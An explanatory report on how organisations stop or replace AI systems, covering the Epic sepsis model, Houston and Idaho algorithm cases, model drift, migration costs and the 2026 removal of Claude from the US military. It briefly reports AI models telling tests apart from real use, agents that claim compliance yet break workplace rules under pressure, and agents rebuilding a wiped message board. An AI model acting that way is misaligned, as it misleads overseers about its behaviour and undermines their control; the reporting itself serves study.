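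In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on data from their own past patients. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that the second version performed better, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. False alarms remain common, and with the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

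Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan findings. Some may have had good reason to keep it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* puts the first version's pooled AUC at 0.65, but nearly all the variation in its data comes from differences between settings rather than chance. A hospital can therefore learn little about its own copy from the average.

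Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without alerts reaching staff, which would have been the cleanest way to find out whether the hospitals should depend on the models. They couldn't, because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care".

### Scores that Houston's school district could not check

From 2011 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers by how much their pupils' test scores grew compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings, which for several years fed into half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. In 2014 the teachers' union sued.

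SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and refused to show them to the teachers or the district, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The district didn't audit the teachers' scores or pay anyone else to do so. When teachers requested the algorithms in the lawsuit and through public-records requests, the district answered that it didn't have them. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher would and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's.

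Magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go ahead. Procedural due process is the constitutional right to a fair chance to contest the loss of something the law protects, in this case a job. He rejected their other claims, including that the ratings were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He didn't order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that when a policy of basing high-stakes decisions on secret algorithms is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

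Nobody had to prove that any score was wrong. Under this reasoning, a public body that can't let people check a system may have to stop using it for that reason alone, whereas for the insurer, a lack of evidence favoured carrying on.

The ruling's practical effect is harder to judge, since the district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016. The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

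### A tool that Idaho could have checked

Idaho's health department built in-house the software that set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community, so it could not blame a supplier. In July 2011 the department changed the tool's weights, many budgets fell, and its notices gave only the new amount, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015). In the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, the recipients' lawyers alleged cuts of up to 42 per cent and said the department had called its methods "secrets".

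A federal court restored the earlier budgets while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld this in 2015. This in effect suspended the new version of the tool. The courts could do it without much disruption because the department already had the earlier figures to fall back on.

In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill described problems that the department could have found at any time. It had started with 3,512 records to build the tool, but only 733 were usable because so many of the rest were wrong, incomplete or impossible to match. Its own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. The department knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year but hadn't done it, and it had never counted how many budgets were too small.

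The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans with Developmental Disabilities* reports that the court held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". Secrecy did affect the appeals. Assessors used a copyrighted booklet to score each person's abilities, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Recipients could look at the questions and answers but couldn't copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Judge Winmill ordered the department to find a way to let them do so.

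The problem came back when Idaho considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher bars Medicaid recipients from reading its manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from recipients throughout the process "defies logic". A deployer that switches suppliers because a tool is secret can easily end up with the same problem.

In Houston and Idaho, people who stood to lose a job or a benefit could demand information only because a public body was making the decision. A private insurer has no such claim against its software supplier, so it has to negotiate audit rights before signing the contract or rely on information duties in laws such as the EU's AI Act.

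### Models that change without notice

An insurer that tested a hosted model in March can't assume it is still using the same model in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, and its code more often failed to run as delivered.

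The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in a model's behaviour does not mean it has lost capability. For example, the newer version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, and the test counted this as a failure even if the code itself was correct.

They were right about the model, but the distinction doesn't help a deployer much. If the insurer's payment software requires a bare number and the model starts adding a polite sentence, payments fail, however capable the model is. A subtler change, such as approving fewer claims with missing receipts, might cause no visible failure.

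Those models are long out of date, but the testing method still works. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some every day, to track changes in ChatGPT. A deployer can do the same on a small scale by rerunning a few hundred old cases each week. The reruns can show that something has changed, but not what changed or why.

Providers now commonly let business customers pin a version. The customer calls a dated model, which should stay the same until the provider retires it, instead of a general name that the provider can switch to a newer model. Pinning doesn't necessarily keep everything around the model unchanged, such as safety filters, and it only helps if the integrator that built the insurer's software has pinned the version.

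Companies differ in the notice they give of changes to their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. All 13 publish a log of changes to their models. But six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions, so their customers may struggle to tell which version they are using. The table gives scores in the areas that matter most to a deployer.

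| Share of points earned | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, including versions and change logs | 75% | 88% | 63% | 100% | 69% |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reports | 57% | 43% | 71% | 100% | 43% |
| Risks and how the developer tested for them | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Information about the model itself | 25% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |

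The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Some of that fall may be due to a harder test, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and others had become stricter. The index also scores whether providers disclose their terms, not how generous those terms are, so a provider that openly promised a week's notice would presumably earn the same point as one that promised a year. It covers the flagship models of May 2025, which the leading developers have since replaced. Even so, IBM's total of 95 makes it hard to argue that commercial pressure forces developers to be secretive. A buyer who cares about transparency can consider it when choosing a supplier.

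### AI that nobody has listed

Suppose the insurer suspends its claims system, but its document scanner and fraud checker still send text to the same hosted model that the claims system used. Nobody listed these products as AI, because staff bought them simply as a scanner and a fraud checker. If wrong refusals continue, managers may conclude that the claims system was not the cause and switch it back on. The continued refusals are misleading evidence, because the suspension left two other products using the model.

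Opacity is more likely to prevent a justified decision to stop when products contain layers of other companies' models. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tools, often with little documentation of what depends on what. They argue that these networks are not modular enough for someone to identify and isolate a failing part. One company's output may also become another's input or training data, which makes a fault harder to trace to its origin.

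Their paper analyses roles and incentives, and it doesn't count how many deployers have unlisted AI. Good figures are hard to come by because an organisation can't report systems it doesn't know about. Developers could help by saying which products use their models, but they disclose little about this. Wan and colleagues found an average score of 29 per cent on questions about who uses a model and in which products. The usual remedy is for the deployer to keep an inventory.

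### Stopping on outcomes alone

A good objection is that a deployer might not need any of this information. A doctor can take a patient off a drug that causes a rash without knowing how the drug works, and an insurer can likewise watch its results and stop the system when they get worse. Watching outcomes doesn't require access to the supplier's code or a theory of why the model behaves as it does. It also catches problems that testing misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

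How well it works depends on how quickly errors show. Let *v* be the number of cases a day, *e* the share in which the system makes a harmful error, *m* the share of those errors that anyone recognises, and *d* the delay in days before an error comes to light. The deployer has a 95 per cent chance of having seen at least one error after about

*d* + 3/(*vem*) days.

Suppose the insurer handles 500 claims a day. If the system garbles one payment letter in ten and every recipient complains at once, the insurer will almost certainly know the same day. If it wrongly refuses one claim in 10,000, the insurer needs 60 days to be almost certain of hearing about a single case, even if every victim complains immediately. If only one victim in ten realises that the refusal was wrong, the wait is 600 days, and if complaints also take six months to arrive, it is more than two years. These figures are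 optimistic, because one wrongful refusal doesn't show that the system is worse than the staff it replaced, who also made mistakes.

Watching outcomes is therefore enough for errors that are frequent, quick to appear and hard to miss, such as code that won't run. It works badly for rare or delayed harm, and doesn't work at all when nobody measures the harm (*m* is zero). Unmeasured harm may be the most common of these three problems. For example, overpaid claimants rarely report the error.

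The sepsis model shows how hard measurement can be, even in a hospital with plenty of data. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so the model may help create the cases it is then counted as having predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version came into use.

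In Houston the outcome was a teacher's effectiveness, which nobody could observe directly. Supervisors' classroom ratings might have served as an independent check on the scores. The teachers alleged that the district pressed supervisors to match those ratings to the scores, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, the district was removing the one signal that could have shown the scores were wrong.

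Idaho had an excellent signal that its budgets might be too small. Staff used to reconsider budgets by hand, and they raised 62 per cent of the ones they looked at. Those cases were probably not typical, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask, but a figure that high should have prompted an investigation. Instead, the department abolished the reconsideration process. In court it pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but hundreds of participants still had budgets that were too small.

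Outcomes are also a poor guide to when a suspended system can safely be turned back on. The system produces no results while it is off, and the deployer can't easily test the provider's assurance that it has fixed the fault without knowing what the fault was. OpenAI had this problem when its agents rebuilt the message board that OpenAI had wiped. A deployer that knows only that results got worse in June can insist on the version it was using in May, if somebody recorded which version that was and the provider still offers it.

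## What has to be rebuilt when a model is removed

Suppose the insurer finally has its evidence and decides to replace the model in its claims system. Software usually refers to a hosted model by a short name, which an engineer can change in a minute. The new model will start answering immediately, and its answers may be better on average than the old one's. But the insurer wrote its instructions, built its search index and connected its payment software with the old model in place, so somebody has to find out which of these still work.

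In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) measured how much code people change when they replace a model. Kim searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for changes that followed the retirement of a model by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The table covers 3,931 of these changes.

| What the application does | Share of changes | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 78% | 2 | 6 |
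| Lets the model use tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents for the model to read | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Over a third of the changes that the search picked up were not real migrations, though the pattern held in a sample that two people checked by hand. Many GitHub projects are also small, so replacing a model in a company's core system probably takes more work than this. Lines of code measure only how much code was written, not the other work involved. Only 4.5 per cent of the programmers' descriptions mentioned a test suite, so most of these projects may have changed models without measuring what else changed.

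### What builds up around a model

Besides a model and code, the insurer's claims system has embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can find similar passages. It may also have agents with a stored memory of earlier cases.

| What builds up | How it depends on the model | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Staff worded them to correct one model's mistakes | Retesting and some rewriting |
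| Output formats | Other software expects an exact layout | Checking that the new model keeps to it |
| Tool definitions | They follow one provider's conventions | Conversion, then checking that the model picks the right tool |
| Fine-tuned weights | They modify one base model | New training on the old examples |
| Embeddings | Software can compare them only with others from the same model | Re-embedding every document |
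| Evaluation sets | They concentrate on the old model's known failures | New cases for new failures |
| Agents and their memory | One model wrote the notes that another must now read | Testing, and sometimes rebuilding from the original records |
| Security approvals | Reviewers approved a particular model on a particular host | A new review |

Staff who read the model's output have also learned which answers to doubt. Palantir had to do this kind of rebuilding in 2026 on Maven, a US military system that used Claude.

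Well before large language models, people knew that such parts were hard to separate. In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, applied the software engineering idea of technical debt, meaning the later maintenance a team takes on by building quickly. One of the paper's principles was "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input can change the effect of all the others.

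Researchers at Google described this principle for models that a company trains itself, but it also applies to the prompts the insurer writes for its hosted model, which it never retrains. Someone may have added a sentence telling the old model to be strict about receipts, because it kept approving claims without them. A new model that follows instructions more literally might refuse claims that never needed a receipt.

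Sculley and colleagues also described undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without any record of that use. Suppose the insurer's finance department copies predicted payouts from the claims system's log into its monthly forecast without telling the claims team. If the claims system stops, the forecast may fail or, worse, continue with last month's figures. If a new model predicts higher payouts, the forecast will rise without anyone in finance knowing why.

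A switch that turns off a model can miss some copies if they are in AI products that nobody listed. It can also stop work that nobody meant to stop if departments use the model's output without declaring it. Access controls prevent this second problem with fairly little work if the insurer sets them up early, because a department then has to ask before it can read the output.

### Moving prompts

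Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, searched for the best prompt for each of several models on a set of programming problems, then tried the prompts on the other models. OpenAI's o3 solved 92.27 per cent of the problems with a prompt tuned for the older GPT-4o and 98.37 per cent with its own. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.70 per cent with GPT-5's prompt and 79.47 per cent with its own.

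These gaps show how far the new model falls short of the best it could have done. But an organisation leaving a harmful system mainly wants to know whether the new model with the old prompt is worse than the system it is replacing. By that standard, an imperfect prompt may be acceptable.

Two other experiments compared each model's ordinary results with its results under a prompt tuned for a different model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which covered 11 models, these borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), they improved results in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven others worse, while another prompt helped all seven. On average, then, borrowed prompts do no serious damage, but it is hard to predict which ones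 will.

Tursio sells software that turns questions in plain English into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names or left out a sorting step, and GPT-4.5-preview sometimes produced output that Tursio's software couldn't read. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

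Each Tursio query makes 33 model calls on average. If 2 per cent of calls failed, independently of each other, about half of all queries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98³³ ≈ 0.49).

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had less trouble with its prompt when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old prompt worked well on the new models and that three ways of adapting it brought no clear improvement.

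At Verint, internal reviews of bias, privacy, licensing and cost ruled out many candidate models before testing began. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models then failed because they couldn't reliably produce the XML layout the product needs. Verint also had to check its automatic scoring, so three people graded 146 answers by hand. One widely used measure, which checks whether an answer is faithful to its sources, had passed roughly 90 per cent of the wrong answers on one test set and 75 per cent on another. Verint chose two models to replace one because its main choice couldn't process files.

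*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of prompts at Amazon on 128,000 product records. Instructions about the meaning of the task carried over well between models, but layout rules and provider-specific conventions often did not. The paper gives the same figure for the manual work on all five models, about 60 person-days each, so it is probably a rough estimate.

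The 60 days seem to have brought little improvement. On Amazon's Nova Lite, the unchanged prompt scored 75.05 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong answers, and an expert's rewritten version scored 76.61. On the stronger Nova Premier, the expert's text prompt did no better than the unchanged one. An automated method with two days of human oversight came within about 0.1 points of the expert's score on Nova Lite.

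### Why a better average is not enough

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, show why it is risky for a deployer to compare only the average scores of the old and new models. They put 900 test items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, to separate real changes from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

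On a test of following instructions, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points, but results on 8.3 per cent of the items got reliably worse. At the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that allowed small formatting differences. Almost all of the loss therefore came from formatting changes that a person might not notice but that would affect payment software.

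These were upgrades within one company's range of models, where one might expect the fewest surprises. The insurer's new model could perform better on average and still treat a group of claimants incorrectly whom the old model treated correctly. The insurer can find such a group only by comparing the two models case by case and running each case more than once.

### Agents and their memory

An agent depends on its model in more ways than a question-and-answer system does. Its harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools and selects the input the model receives at each step. Developers increasingly tune harnesses automatically, by having an agent attempt many tasks and revising the harness to fix what went wrong.

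Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a tuned harness still helps after a change of model. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness tuned for one model lowered another model's success rate on software security tasks by 12.2 percentage points. The same harness raised the success rate of a weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, by 24.5 points, but a harness tuned for Gemma itself raised it by 32.2. *VERSE* (2026) reports an average gain close to zero when ten tuned harnesses were moved to a new model.

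By contrast, *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex helped all six other models it was tried on. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) found gains in all five of its tests with other models or settings. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model performed robustly in eight harness configurations, though as the developer it has an interest in reporting this.

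*VERSE* suggests a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Fixes carry over to another model if they correct mistakes that many models make, such as misplacing quotation marks in a command, but not if they correct one model's peculiarities. A deployer that records why it made each change would at least know which ones to question first.

How reliably an agent follows rules can also change when its model is replaced. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same role description, invented memories of resisting pressure, and workplace rules. Over 5,760 runs, they asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then placed it in such a conflict. The models' answers always indicated strong compliance. With the shared role and memories, Gemma then broke the rules in 2.9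 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 per cent and GLM in 6.2 per cent.

Moving this agent from Gemma to GLM would therefore have more than doubled its violations, and the operator wouldn't have learned this by asking the agent. The differences are small in absolute terms, though, and the one between DeepSeek and GLM was within the noise. The role description and memories improved Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two models. This is more worrying for a deployer, because a safeguard that consists of written instructions may stop working when the model is replaced.

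Replacing a model can also affect how well an agent's stored memory works. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, created 48 long histories with 160 questions about each, and had two small models, Llama and Qwen, record them in different formats. When one model used the other's free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. Accuracy barely changed when the notes had a fixed structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday".

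The asymmetry probably reflects how well each model takes notes. In an early check, Qwen's notes kept 86 per cent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 65 per cent. A new model can't recover a fact the old one never wrote down. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair the notes using only the notes, they reached their target of 90 per cent recovery in none of the 48 cases. With the original histories, in one of the two directions, they reached it in 34 of 48. An insurer that deletes its case records and keeps only the agent's summaries may therefore be unable to rebuild the agent's memory for any other model.

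### The cost of computing and the cost of checking

Re-embedding can be quick and inexpensive, even though it involves every document the insurer has. If those documents contain 50 million passages of 400 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the insurer has to re-embed 20 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, this costs $2,000. At 5 million tokens a minute, it takes 4,000 minutes, or just under three days.

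These assumptions are realistic. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) quotes OpenAI prices of $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens. At those prices, the bill would be between $400 and $2,600.

Suppose the insurer uses the model in 40 workflows, such as sorting letters or estimating repair costs, and revalidating each one takes three person-weeks. The total is 120 person-weeks, or 20 weeks for a team of six. At $4,000 a person-week, this would cost $480,000, which is 240 times the cost of re-embedding. Even if each workflow took only a day to check, the work would take eight person-weeks and cost $32,000, still 16 times as much as re-embedding.

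Verint has had to replace its models roughly every 12 months. If the insurer did the same, revalidation would keep more than two people busy all year, even in a year with no emergency.

Automation can reduce this work. At Amazon's rate of two days of human effort per workflow, 40 workflows would need 16 person-weeks. AI tools already do a good deal of the rewriting, and 43 per cent of the code changes that Kim matched to a retirement listed an AI assistant as co-author. But Amazon could automate so much because it already had 128,000 labelled examples, about half of them checked by people. A deployer without a good set of known answers can generate new prompts in an afternoon and still not know whether they work. The evaluation set is probably the part of the insurer's system most worth keeping up to date.

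Because re-embedding is fairly cheap, attempts to avoid it are less useful than they look. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes a learned translation that lets a new embedding model search the old index while re-embedding continues in the background. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested five kinds of adapter and argue that adapters have been judged against the wrong baseline, because one is worth using only if it finds documents better than the old model did. In one typical upgrade, the old model achieved 94.7 per cent of the new model's performance, while the best adapter reached 64 per cent. They also point out that an organisation that wants to retire its old index has to re-embed every document eventually, whichever method it chooses.

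Re-embedding only part of an index is also a bad idea. Goyal and Ray found that an index with half old and half new embeddings gained about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 12 for a fully re-embedded one. The old and new embeddings had the same number of dimensions, so the software raised no error.

The insurer can keep its index unchanged if it replaces only the model that writes the answers. But if it loses access to a hosted embedding model, it can't search the index, even though it owns every number in it, because the same model has to embed each new question. It would have to use ordinary keyword search for the three days.

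### An abstraction layer

Engineers usually recommend an abstraction layer, a piece of software that sits between the insurer's applications and the models. The applications send every request to the layer in one standard form, and the layer translates it for whichever model is in use. LiteLLM and OpenRouter are examples. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues similarly suggested wrapping software packages in a common interface to make them easier to replace.

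With a layer, the insurer doesn't have to edit 40 workflows to change one name. But the layer doesn't make prompts work on a new model or check any claims, so almost all of the 120 person-weeks of work remain. It also makes the insurer dependent on the company or volunteers who maintain it, and if it fails, every workflow stops at once. To use features that only one provider offers, the insurer has to bypass the layer, which leaves those workflows as hard to move as before.

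There is little evidence that layers help much in practice. Only 3 per cent of the migrations that Kim studied took place in code that already had one. Of these, 70 per cent came after the old model had shut down, compared with 72 per cent of those without a layer. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines, while those without one added 8. The projects with layers were probably more complicated to begin with, so the comparison can't show whether a layer makes the change smaller.

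A layer may be more useful for stopping a model than for replacing it. If every request passes through the layer, the insurer can see which workflows use which model and can cut off a model everywhere with a single setting. This works only if no department has its own direct connection to a model.

### Open-weight models run in-house

The other standard remedy is for the insurer to run a model with freely available weights on its own computers. Nobody outside can withdraw that copy, so the insurer can keep its prompts, embeddings and agent memory unchanged for years. This addresses the problem Hopkins and colleagues describe, where applications built around one model's peculiarities become costly to "transplant" and so keep customers with its provider.

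In exchange, the insurer needs suitable hardware, engineers who can run it, and someone to fix security problems in the surrounding software. If only two engineers understand the installation and both resign, it may be harder to restore than a hosted service. Cost can also rule the option out. Verint rejected some models because keeping customers' data outside the United States would have required dedicated hosting that was too expensive.

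Running a model in-house protects the insurer only against changes that somebody else makes. If the insurer wants to remove the model because it makes errors, the insurer still has to revalidate 40 workflows on a different one.

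## Removing Claude from the US military in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, within six months. The department's staff and contractors had built their work around Claude and had to rebuild it. The department finished the removal in early October, about five weeks late. Two lawsuits and accounts from many officials make this probably the best-documented case of a large deployer removing a model it depended on.

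### How the dependence arose

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits. In March 2025 the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

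The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons.

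Claude was likely to be hardest to remove from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Reuters reported that developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows in Maven. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the department and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, at least five times as much as Anthropic's agreement with the department. Palantir supplied Claude within Maven, so the department could have cancelled Anthropic's agreement and still had Claude there.

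### The dispute

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on what the military does, and that a supplier should not add its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The Pentagon said in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command"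 (quoted in Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch from Claude to another supplier if it wanted to.

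At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. That was true of the market, but apparently not of the classified networks, where no other company's model was known to be running. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, and the second makes sense only if the department thought it needed Claude.

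### The order and the exemption for the military

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said Anthropic would continue to serve the department for no more than six months.

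Sources date the designation differently because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March, and the Pentagon made a public statement on 5 March (Fortune, 2026). In a court brief, Anthropic (2026) says that it received the determination itself only on 19 March. There were also two designations, under two statutes, so two courts ruled on them.

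On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. That period ended on 1 September.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an organisation would know its dependencies and alternatives before announcing a stop. These agencies could apparently block a chat tool in days, but it's hard to tell how much work they lost as a result.

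The military's leaders did not think they had that option. They called Anthropic a threat to national security but required it to keep supplying them for six months, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in its emergency motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran. Capital Brief, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that Maven, which included Claude, was helping to identify and prioritise targets in real time.

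Continued use of Claude is weak evidence that nobody believed it was dangerous, because a deployer without a fallback may keep running a system it distrusts. The California court had better evidence, including an email about a draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Delay, and why some of it was sensible

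Orders to stop using Claude met a good deal of resistance. In March, Reuters reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. Developers were unhappy about losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data. An official said that some people had gone back to Microsoft Excel for queries that Claude used to handle, a change the official considered wasteful.

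The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to remove Claude slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were unsure whether to switch quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it.

Waiting could be a reasonable bet. Suppose moving off Claude costs an agency *M*, and leaving the work until the last minute adds *L*. If the agency thinks the ban will end with probability *p* before it has to move, waiting saves money on average when

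*pM* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If moving off Claude costs $10 million, and waiting adds $5 million if the agency then has to rush, waiting has the lower expected cost when the chance of a settlement is better than one in three. Waiting has the option value Fisher described because the agency expects to learn something before it commits. This calculation leaves out any harm from keeping Claude in the meantime, which was the government's stated reason for the ban.

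The email of 4 March suggests that a settlement was a real possibility. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked one of the two designations, which must have encouraged the staff who were waiting. But on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, and the removal continued. Staff who had waited now had less time to do the same work.

### Forecast and outcome

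Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the most pessimistic public forecast. He told Reuters in March that certification could take 12 to 18 months when one system replaced another.

In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July, more than four months after the order, the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which cites a memo obtained by *Breaking Defense*. TechNews describes this as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline, although the original 180 days also ended on 1 September. The department may have extended its deadline, or the 180 days may have been counted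 from different dates.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was done, that the department would finish by the end of the month, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It is unclear from his remarks whether he was counting systems, users or workloads. If the figure is roughly right, the move would have finished around 2 October at an even pace.

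The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026) writes in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the story, that the removal was delayed by about two months because Claude was in so many systems. The delay was closer to five weeks, counting from the original target of the end of August.

| Forecast or event | Date |
|---|---|
| Six months from the order of 27 February | 27 August 2026 |
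| 180 days from the memo of 5 March | 1 September 2026 |
| Michael's forecast in September | 30 September 2026 |
| BBC report that use had ended | 5 October 2026 |
| Saunders's 12 to 18 months, counted from March | March to September 2027 |

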